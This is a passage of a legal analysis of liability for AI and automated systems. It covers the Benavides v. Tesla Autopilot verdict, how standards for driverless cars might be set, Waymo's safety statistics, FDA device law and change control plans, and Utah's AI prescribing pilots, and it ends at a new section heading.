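National versions of the directive also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules. Freeman and colleagues report that Danish courts could order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information, while Finnish courts could control only how the company presents evidence it already has. This difference could decide a case in which a developer has millions of raw test results but no summary of them.

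### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The American claim over the skipped test fails at that step. Kierans and colleagues note that the Union abandoned the proposal in early 2025. A business that loses money because of a faulty model, or a person whom a hiring system unfairly rejects, generally has no claim under the product rules. Such claimants must use other national or European laws, and in an ordinary fault claim they still have to connect the developer's lapse to the model's output.

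## Self-driving and driver-assistance cases

The chatbot suits described so far have settled or are still under way, but juries have judged driver-assistance software. The most important verdict came in *Benavides v. Tesla*, over a crash that the car recorded in detail. A human was supposed to be driving in that case. When a car is fully driverless, a court has to decide how well the software should drive, which is a harder question.

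### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee regularly drove a 2019 Tesla Model S about 100 miles between Boca Raton and Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot for most of the way. Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but it doesn't make the car self-driving, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened on 25 April 2019.

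That night McGee was driving toward a T-junction on Card Sound Road, which had two lanes and was mostly unlit. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Pressing it overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

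The car had detected the stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of any of them and never braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

A rough calculation shows what a warning might have achieved. The recording shows the car detecting the stop sign from 61 metres away. In the reconstruction that Tesla's experts used, the Tahoe stood about 42 metres beyond the sign:

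distance to the Tahoe ≈ 61 + 42 = 103 metres

time at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second) ≈ 3.7 seconds

A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered 42 metres before braking, and hard braking would have taken about another 55. If the car had sounded an alarm at that moment and McGee had reacted that quickly, he would have had just enough room to stop. With a slower reaction he would still have hit the Tahoe, but at a lower speed.

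McGee's history with Autopilot was as damaging to Tesla as the crash data. After three warnings about inattention, the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 of these lockouts in the three months he owned the car. He got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from another lockout. Tesla's system recorded all this and kept allowing him to turn Autopilot back on.

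Benavides's family and Angulo brought four claims. Bloom sent two of them, defective design and failure to warn, to the jury and let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. She dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims themselves hadn't relied on anything Tesla said.

Bloom also dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the one Tesla meant to build. They argued instead that mistakes in developing artificial intelligence might count as manufacturing defects, and that she should wait because experts hadn't yet worked out how to classify them, an argument she called "specious".

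The warning claim survived because of how Tesla delivered its warnings. On-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention that they might otherwise kill someone, so Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual clearly warned of injury and death. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat the claim, but the plaintiffs' expert said the electronic manual was hard to reach through the car's touchscreen. A jury could therefore find that Tesla was to blame for his not reading it.

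### Three theories of what was wrong with Autopilot

The plaintiffs relied on Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Bloom's order describes three design faults that the two experts found in Autopilot.

The first was that Tesla let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. According to the manual, automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, but Card Sound Road had cross traffic, sharp curves, cyclists and pedestrians. The car had identified the type of road and lowered its maximum speed accordingly. One of Tesla's own experts admitted that the company could have blocked Autopilot there. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, had recommended such limits after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, and General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise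 system to suitable roads.

Cummings connected this fault to the training data. She said that, according to the manual, people labelled barriers for the car's vision system only on or near freeways and highways. Tesla was therefore letting drivers use the system in places where it had not been taught what to look for. An expert can make this criticism by comparing the data a developer prepared with the places where the developer allowed the product to work, without inspecting the model's weights.

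The second fault was weak monitoring of the driver. Autopilot measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and McGee had a hand on the wheel while he was looking for his phone. Cummings said a camera pointed at his face would have worked better. Moore proposed a longer penalty of a week without Autopilot after each lockout. He reasoned that McGee, who used the system for at least 84 per cent of his driving time, would either have been more attentive to avoid losing it or have lost it before the crash.

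Tesla objected that a different rule would have changed the timing of all the earlier lockouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury, because an expert doesn't have to be certain. Moore's evidence about how drivers respond to suspensions was thin, and some of it came from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But Tesla had since adopted its own suspension policy, which made it awkward for the company to argue that suspensions don't work.

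The third alleged fault was that the car did not sound an alarm or brake for obstacles it had detected. This claim came closest to challenging the decision-making software itself, and the ruling on it matters most for other learned systems.

### An expert who couldn't say how to fix the software

Cummings could not say how Tesla should have designed the software that decided whether to brake. She testified that questions about improving it were for Tesla's engineers. Tesla argued that this made her opinion unreliable, since she didn't know enough about how Autopilot worked with the emergency brakes to say that the car should have stopped.

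Bloom held that such an explanation was "unnecessary". Under *Aubin*, the asbestos case, Florida doesn't require an alternative design, so Cummings didn't have to write a better braking program or find another car that would have stopped. She could tell the jury that the car performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, and support this with the recording and Tesla's public statements.

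This removes a serious obstacle for plaintiffs, since even the developer of a learned system often can't say which change would have prevented a particular mistake. In a state that requires an alternative design, Cummings's testimony probably would not have been enough on its own to support the braking theory. The theories about roads and monitoring would have been stronger, because the experts could point to specific changes and other companies that had made them.

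The ruling decided only what the jury could hear. Florida still expects expert testimony in a design case, and Tesla was free to rebut it. One of its experts, Ryan Harrington, had driven three other 2019 cars, a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, towards stationary vehicles to test their warnings and brakes. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph as too different from the crash, but she admitted his night-time tests at about 60 mph. Moore also conceded that the angle of the Tahoe, the poor light and the speed were among the likely reasons the car hadn't reacted.

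Tesla's publicity largely explains how consumers could have expected this car to stop even if no car on sale could have done so. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car's radar would make it brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship". McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car. A company that promises more than the industry can deliver has weak grounds for complaint when jurors judge it by that promise.

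### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards: $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two figures are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million:

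33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Most of the money was therefore punitive damages, which depended on the jury's view of what Tesla knew. Bloom had let the jury decide that question partly because the safety board had warned Tesla years earlier and Tesla was able to fix the problem.

Tesla (2025) asked her to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It made four main arguments about liability:

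- **No car could have stopped.** In 2019, emergency braking systems reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Making them react to objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and dangerous braking for nothing.
- **The detection wasn't available to the brakes.** The car had noticed the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for future features but can't control the car.
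- **Tesla followed industry practice.** More than 70 models offered driver assistance, and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it by location. The Cadillac allowed hands-free driving, so it needed tighter limits. Only four cars monitored drivers with a camera.
- **McGee was the sole cause.** He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching.

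The first two arguments are strong against the braking theory. Shadow mode matters especially for learned systems, because developers commonly test new software by running it silently before relying on it. If a court treats everything such software detects as something the product "knew", developers have a reason to stop running it. But shadow mode doesn't help Tesla with the other two theories, because Tesla didn't need better perception to block Autopilot on Card Sound Road or to suspend a driver after his tenth lockout.

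Industry practice is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle what is reasonable. The argument about McGee is also weaker than it sounds. The jury gave him most of the blame, and the plaintiffs agreed that he was negligent, but they argued that Autopilot encouraged inattention like his and that Tesla had 23 warnings about him in particular. Causation is the most doubtful part of the case, because drivers were dropping phones and missing stop signs long before Autopilot existed, and both experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without it.

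Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. A year earlier, a Florida appeal court had ruled for Tesla on punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a suit over another fatal Autopilot crash. It held that the record didn't show Tesla knew its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. Bloom had distinguished that case before trial because the plaintiffs before her had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

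The case then went to the federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, a cap they say Florida law requires. The cap would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, and the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending at that point.

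### Ordinary choices around the learned part

Almost everything the plaintiffs proved against Tesla concerned choices that employees had made and could describe: which roads to allow, how long a lockout should last, which sensor to use, where to put the warnings and what to call the product. Only the braking theory concerned how the software interpreted its sensor data. Tesla's motion asked for a new trial if even one theory lacked evidence, so the verdict does not show which theories the jurors found convincing.

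Lawyers suing over other learned systems can take the same approach. They may find in a chatbot's logs, for example, that one user set off the same safety warning 23 times and that the developer kept the conversation going. The approach works when a product has safeguards around the model and a person is expected to supervise it, but it helps much less when the software makes a bad decision by itself.

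### Tesla's earlier wins and later settlements

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In Los Angeles, Justine Hsu said that her Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot and that the airbag had broken her jaw. The jury awarded her nothing. The Riverside County case concerned Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. His passengers blamed Autopilot. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

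Several facts may explain why *Benavides* ended differently. Hsu had used the product herself, and Tesla could tell jurors that it had warned her, whereas Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to anything. The Riverside plaintiffs also had to prove a manufacturing defect and couldn't establish that the software was driving, while the Florida plaintiffs had detailed data from the car. With so few trials, differences between the juries may also explain part of the outcome.

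Tesla has since settled at least two suits over deaths, avoiding further trials. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S was traveling at about 70 mph when it hit a fire engine parked across a California highway. The judge had allowed a claim that Tesla's statements about Autopilot were fraudulent to proceed. In June 2026, Tesla had settled another suit, over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving software. The terms of the September settlement are confidential, so other developers can learn little from it about what a jury would have required.

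### When the software is the driver

When a fully driverless car crashes, nobody in it can be blamed for not paying attention. A victim can still bring a claim over the car's design, but another approach is to judge the car's driving as a court would judge a person's.

In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a motorcyclist alleged that a self-driving car had itself driven carelessly. Oscar Nilsson was riding in San Francisco in December 2017 behind a Chevrolet Bolt that was driving itself, with a backup driver inside. The Bolt began to change lanes, then returned to its original lane and collided with him as he moved forward. Nilsson sued only for negligence and didn't claim that the car was defective. General Motors admitted in its answer that the Bolt was required to use reasonable care in driving, but denied that it had failed to do so and blamed Nilsson. The parties settled in 2018, so no court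 ruled on his theory.

Nilsson's approach is attractive because it makes the case an ordinary traffic dispute. The jury decides who had the right of way and whether a careful driver would have returned to the lane, and no one has to examine the training data. But a car can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so a court would have to treat the software's driving as the company's own, much as an employer answers for an employee's driving. The company would then be liable for a driving error even if its engineers had taken every reasonable precaution, a stricter standard than in the usual negligence claim against a developer.

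### Which driver should the software match?

A court judging the driving needs a standard of comparison, which could be a competent human driver, the average driver or the best available automated system.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the safety principles the government uses to decide which vehicles may drive themselves must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This rule is for regulators and doesn't determine who pays after a crash, but it resembles the rule that courts apply to people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, even though she was doing her best.

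The average driver is an easier standard to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. About 30 per cent of American traffic deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. A system could beat the average just because it cannot get drunk, while still making mistakes that no attentive person would make. Nobody would accept it as a defence if a human driver claimed to be better than an average that includes drunk drivers.

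The choice of human driver used for comparison can matter a great deal. In 2022 researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a model of a human who is sober and always watching the road. The modelled human avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent, a much smaller advantage than a comparison with the drivers who actually crashed would suggest. The result depends on Waymo's own model of human reactions, which a plaintiff's expert would challenge.

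The most demanding standard would compare each system with the best one available. It would push companies to keep improving, but taken literally it would make every company except the safest one negligent. A company whose system prevents thousands of injuries isn't careless merely because a rival's prevents a few more. The comparison is more useful as evidence that a certain kind of crash was avoidable. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once automated systems are clearly safer than people, courts might eventually judge human drivers by the machines' standard.

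The choice of comparison can decide a case. Suppose that over a certain distance average drivers have 20 injury crashes, competent and attentive drivers have 10, a company's cars have 6 and its best rival's cars have 4. The company passes if its cars are compared with either group of drivers, but fails if they are compared with its rival's cars. All four figures are averages, though, so they don't show whether a competent driver would have avoided the particular crash before the court.

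### Geistfeld's proposal for testing before sale

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geistfeld proposed judging the design of a self-driving system by its fleet's average safety. One person's driving record is too short to be very informative, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the fleet's combined record measures how well the design drives. Under his proposal, a manufacturer would satisfy its duty to design the system safely if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and would stay liable for such things as programming errors and broken hardware.

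The proposal would give manufacturers a clear target, and juries wouldn't have to redesign the software after each crash. But a manufacturer whose system is already twice as safe would have little legal reason to add an inexpensive safeguard that made it three times as safe. The distinction between a programming error and an accepted limitation is also hard to apply to learned software, because nobody programmed the error. Manufacturers would also find it difficult to prove before sale that a system is twice as safe, at least for the worst outcome.

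### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven many miles without killing anyone. That is encouraging, but it could be luck. If the true chance of a death is *p* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

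*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after zero events in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. The rule also gives the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for the chatbot that 10,000 simulated people used without harm.

American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to drive a very long way to show that it does better:

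| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driving | 1.2 | 250 million |
| The same, without the 30% of deaths in drunk-driving crashes | 0.84 | about 357 million |
| Twice as safe as average | 0.6 | 500 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need more than 11 years to meet the first standard and almost 23 to meet Geistfeld's. If one death occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need about 395 million miles to show that the fleet was better than average.

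Software updates make it harder to prove a car's safety from the miles it has driven. If retraining changes how the car drives, some of the earlier miles are no longer evidence of how it drives now. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so a developer should still count some of the earlier miles, but not all of them. No developer can realistically prove a low death rate before release. It has to rely on simulations, test tracks and data on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count, and then keep measuring after release.

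### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at the company. The study covers trips without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. In July 2025, Waymo announced that its total had passed 100 million miles.

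The researchers counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal government. They based the human benchmark on police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo wasn't carrying the public at the time, and adjusted for human crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

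Differences that large are hard to dismiss, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Waymo's staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check the federal reports. The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes, so it reflects average drivers rather than competent ones. A driverless taxi also carries one fewer person who could be injured. The results apply to the cities and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate.

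Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed some of these objections by examining liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to produce about 26 bodily injury claims over that distance, and Waymo had two. Claims are better evidence of fault than crash counts, because insurers pay mainly when their driver was to blame. The reduction was nearly as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving new cars. But two claims is a small number, and Waymo helped write this study too.

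Neither study can show much about deaths. Even if Waymo had had no fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound at:

3 ÷ 56.7 million ≈ 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles

That is more than four times the national average. The record also depends on which crashes are counted. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco rammed a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was involved in a fatal crash that it did nothing to cause. A fair comparison has to treat such crashes the same way for human and automated drivers.

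### A good average and an avoidable crash

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have realised that somebody might be under the car. The month before, Cruise had published figures showing that its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers.

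Those figures would be a poor defence to her claim. A taxi driver who runs a red light is negligent even if he has driven perfectly for thirty years, and his record doesn't reduce what he owes. The same should be true of a company whose software makes an error that a competent driver would have avoided.

A company that pays for its avoidable crashes can still have a large advantage over the drivers it replaces. In the earlier example, average drivers had 20 crashes, and suppose they were at fault in 12. The company's cars had 6, of which a competent driver would have avoided 2. If every crash costs $1 million, the drivers owe $12 million and the company owes $2 million. The main objection to this liability, that it punishes the safer product, would be much stronger against punitive damages large enough to cancel the advantage.

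A fleet's average safety record matters more in a design claim, where the question is whether the company should have built the software differently. A change that would have prevented one crash might cause two others, and fleet data are the best way to find out. But a good average doesn't rule out a change that would have made the cars safer. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Its overall record was excellent at the time, but an update could still make the cars safer around children.

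## What medical device law adds

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they are sold, whereas no federal agency has to approve a car's driving software before it goes on American roads. The kind of review a device gets largely determines whether an injured patient can sue the maker under state law.

### Premarket approval and 510(k) clearance

Congress set up the system in 1976, after thousands of lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III.

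Premarket approval is the demanding route for Class III devices. The maker must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the application includes reports of all known studies, a full account of how the device works and how it is made, and the proposed label. The FDA weighs probable benefits against probable risks, so it can approve a dangerous device that patients badly need. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. After approval, the maker needs permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

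To get 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions about safety. In the 1980s, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for approval and 20 hours reviewing one for clearance, according to figures cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

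A less common route, De Novo classification, is for devices of low or moderate risk with no existing equivalent. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the image. Developers can then seek clearance for later devices by comparing them with the first one.

### *Lohr* and *Riegel*

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 and told its maker, Medtronic, not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the lead's safety. When Lohr sued for negligence and strict liability, Medtronic relied on a clause in the 1976 law that bars states from setting device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

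The Supreme Court let Lohr's claims proceed. The FDA had reviewed the lead for clearance by comparing it with older leads, and had not required any particular design. The federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to almost all devices, and the court thought them too general to displace her claims.

Charles Riegel's case had the opposite result. In 1996 his doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in his coronary artery to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and he needed an emergency bypass. The FDA had given this catheter premarket approval. By eight votes to one, the court held that federal law barred the Riegels' claims for strict liability, breach of implied warranty and negligence in design, testing and labelling. If a jury decided that the catheter should have been safer,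 New York would in effect be adding a requirement to a design that the FDA had already approved.

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion also relies on the familiar problem that jurors in a design case never see the patients the design helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she doubted that Congress meant a law protecting patients to block their lawsuits.

*Riegel* allows "parallel" claims, in which the plaintiff alleges that the maker broke a federal requirement and that state law forbids the same conduct. If Medtronic had built Riegel's catheter differently from the approved specification, he could have argued that his claim added nothing to federal requirements. But a plaintiff who objects to the approved design itself usually has no claim. Premarket approval therefore works as a broad safe harbour (a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions),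 whereas clearance gives the maker very little protection.

### The route most AI devices take

Nearly all AI devices reach the market by clearance. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counts the entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices as of 5 September 2026:

| Route | AI devices | Share | Effect on state claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% | *Lohr* leaves most of them |
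| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | Neither case decided this |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% | *Riegel* bars most of them |

A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 went through clearance, which is the same share. The FDA cautions that its list is incomplete, because the agency finds AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries.

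Most patients hurt by an AI device can therefore sue under state law. Winters, who says ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner, can too. IntuitionLabs cites a June 2026 congressional research brief that found the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, so OpenAI has no premarket approval to rely on in its defence.

FDA clearance by itself is weak evidence that a learned device is safe, because the clinical evidence behind these devices is often limited. IntuitionLabs summarises a study of 903 AI devices in which the FDA's documents reported clinical performance data for only about half. For another quarter, the documents stated that no one had done a performance study. Only 2 per cent of the devices with a clinical study had a randomised trial. Another study, of 1,357 devices, found that researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as death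 or hospital readmission.

### Change control plans

The rule that a maker needs permission for significant changes suits a catheter, which stays the same for years. It suits a learned system badly, because the developer may want to retrain it every few months. A predetermined change control plan deals with this by getting the FDA's agreement to future changes in advance. The developer submits the plan along with the device and describes:

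- the changes it expects to make,
- how it will develop, test and release each one, and
- what effect the changes could have on benefits and risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs one.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them. The FDA published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. One device with a plan is Cardiac Guidance, which the FDA cleared in January 2025. It helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. IntuitionLabs reports that few developers have used these plans so far.

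A court could use a plan like this to help define due care for a system that keeps changing. The developer writes it before anyone is hurt, so hindsight doesn't distort it. A jury can also compare it with the release records without understanding the model's weights. Such a plan would have required OpenAI to decide, before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which tests a new version must pass and whether its expert testers' unease could stop a launch.

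But a developer can faithfully follow a bad plan. Suppose a tumour detector finds 90 per cent of cancers, and its plan allows an update if the detection rate falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates that comply with the plan, the detector could find only 80 per cent of cancers. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

The test might also be too small. If the test set contains 500 cancers and the detector finds 90 per cent of them, the margin of error is:

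standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

95% interval ≈ 90% ± 2.6 percentage points

So this test can't reliably detect a one-point loss. Narrowing the margin of error to one point would take about 3,500 cancers, though the developer could use fewer by running both versions on the same images and studying the cases where they disagree.

The legal effect of a plan probably depends on whether the FDA cleared or approved the device. For a cleared device, *Lohr* suggests that following the plan wouldn't bar a claim. For an approved device, the plan is part of the approval, so *Riegel* would probably protect an updated version that stayed within the plan but might not protect one that went beyond it. Both cases were decided long before the first such plan, so neither considered one.

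In negligence, a plan is best used as a minimum. A developer that skips a test it promised the FDA has little excuse, but one that runs every promised test may still be careless if doctors have started reporting an error that nobody anticipated when the developer wrote the plan.

### How plaintiffs have fared over medical software

Courts have decided few cases about medical software, and the best-known ones involve code written by hand. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a fault in a heart monitor's software overheated a catheter and burned a patient's heart during surgery. The company had known about the fault for years. A Washington appeals court upheld the verdict against it, including punitive damages.

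Roland Mracek blamed his injuries on a surgical robot that had displayed error messages and stopped working during his prostate operation, and he relied on the malfunction doctrine. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because he had no expert. The robot had obviously failed, but without an expert, jurors couldn't tell whether a defect had caused the failure or whether the failure had caused his injuries. Patients suing over a machine-learned device will often have the same difficulty proving that it injured them, because they were usually ill already.

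A third case, *Dalton v. Animas Corp.* (2012), concerned an insulin pump. According to the law firm Sidley, the federal court in Kentucky said the manufacturer must consider that low blood sugar can leave users unable to think clearly. Similar reasoning would help people suing over chatbots, because a developer that knows many suicidal or feverish people use its product could not design it only for calm, careful readers.

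Sidley expects plaintiffs to have trouble with claims about false alarms. Its example is a health app that wrongly tells a woman she is at risk of a disease, leading her to pay for unnecessary tests. Ordinary consumers probably expect some false alarms, and an app that gave fewer might miss more disease. The firm is advising device makers, but the argument is sound if the app's error rate is reasonable for what it does.

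### The learned intermediary rule

In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device has to warn the doctor, but not the patient, about its risks. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule, where "learned" means educated. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, can understand a technical warning, and decides whether the treatment is worth the risk. The maker of a tumour detector would therefore explain the detector's error rate to the radiologist.

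Warning the doctor isn't always enough. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's highest court held that the maker of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it, since the hospital decides which surgeons may use it. Under the Third Restatement, a maker must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Mass vaccination is the traditional example, because people may be vaccinated without any doctor considering their individual case.

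A chatbot that gives medical advice to the public is in much the same position. No clinician stands between ChatGPT and Winters, so OpenAI can't say it left the warnings to his doctor. Other systems fall in between, and Utah is running an experiment that moves step by step from one situation to the other.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Then, until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the system issues them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

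The learned intermediary rule makes sense in the first stage because a doctor considers the case before the patient gets the medicine and can act on a warning from the developer. In the second stage, the doctor sees the case too late to prevent the prescription but perhaps soon enough to stop the treatment. In the third stage, most patients never have a doctor consider their case.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is still issued under the licence of a physician, who is the official prescriber. But the learned intermediary rule depends on a doctor's judgement, and a physician can be the official prescriber without exercising any. If Nolla argued that this physician was the learned intermediary for a patient in the third stage, a court should reject the argument unless the physician had looked at that patient's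 case.

Under Utah's agreement, patients keep all their usual claims, including malpractice, so the company doesn't have the sort of protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. The company can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of use, and it must either carry insurance that covers AI-related risks or set aside money for them.

The early stages can catch common errors but not rare ones. By the rule of three, if none of the first 100 patients gets a harmful prescription, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, and if none of the first 500 does, it is probably below 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes would cause a rash, but it would be a poor basis for letting a system prescribe insulin by itself. The Office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm.

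Weekly samples are slow to reveal a problem that develops later. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and an update makes one in 200 harmful. The chance that a week's sample includes a harmful one is:

1 − (199 ÷ 200)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

It would take about seven weeks to have an even chance of seeing one. The company could do better by checking the riskiest prescriptions rather than a random sample, and by rechecking every prescription for a while after each update.

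An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the details of a review matter. Since January 2026, the state has let a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, with physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The real-time checks therefore average little more than one per drug. The state has since changed the agreement so that physicians must approve the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs in advance.

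The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April about the Doctronic agreement. In reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said that its safeguards, starting with full physician review, were meant to "replicate the standard of care". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that review in pilots like these becomes occasional instead of continuous. Less supervision may be reasonable for a system that has proved reliable, but the state's comparison with ordinary medical care becomes much less convincing once physicians stop checking every case.

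### The Swedish mammography trial

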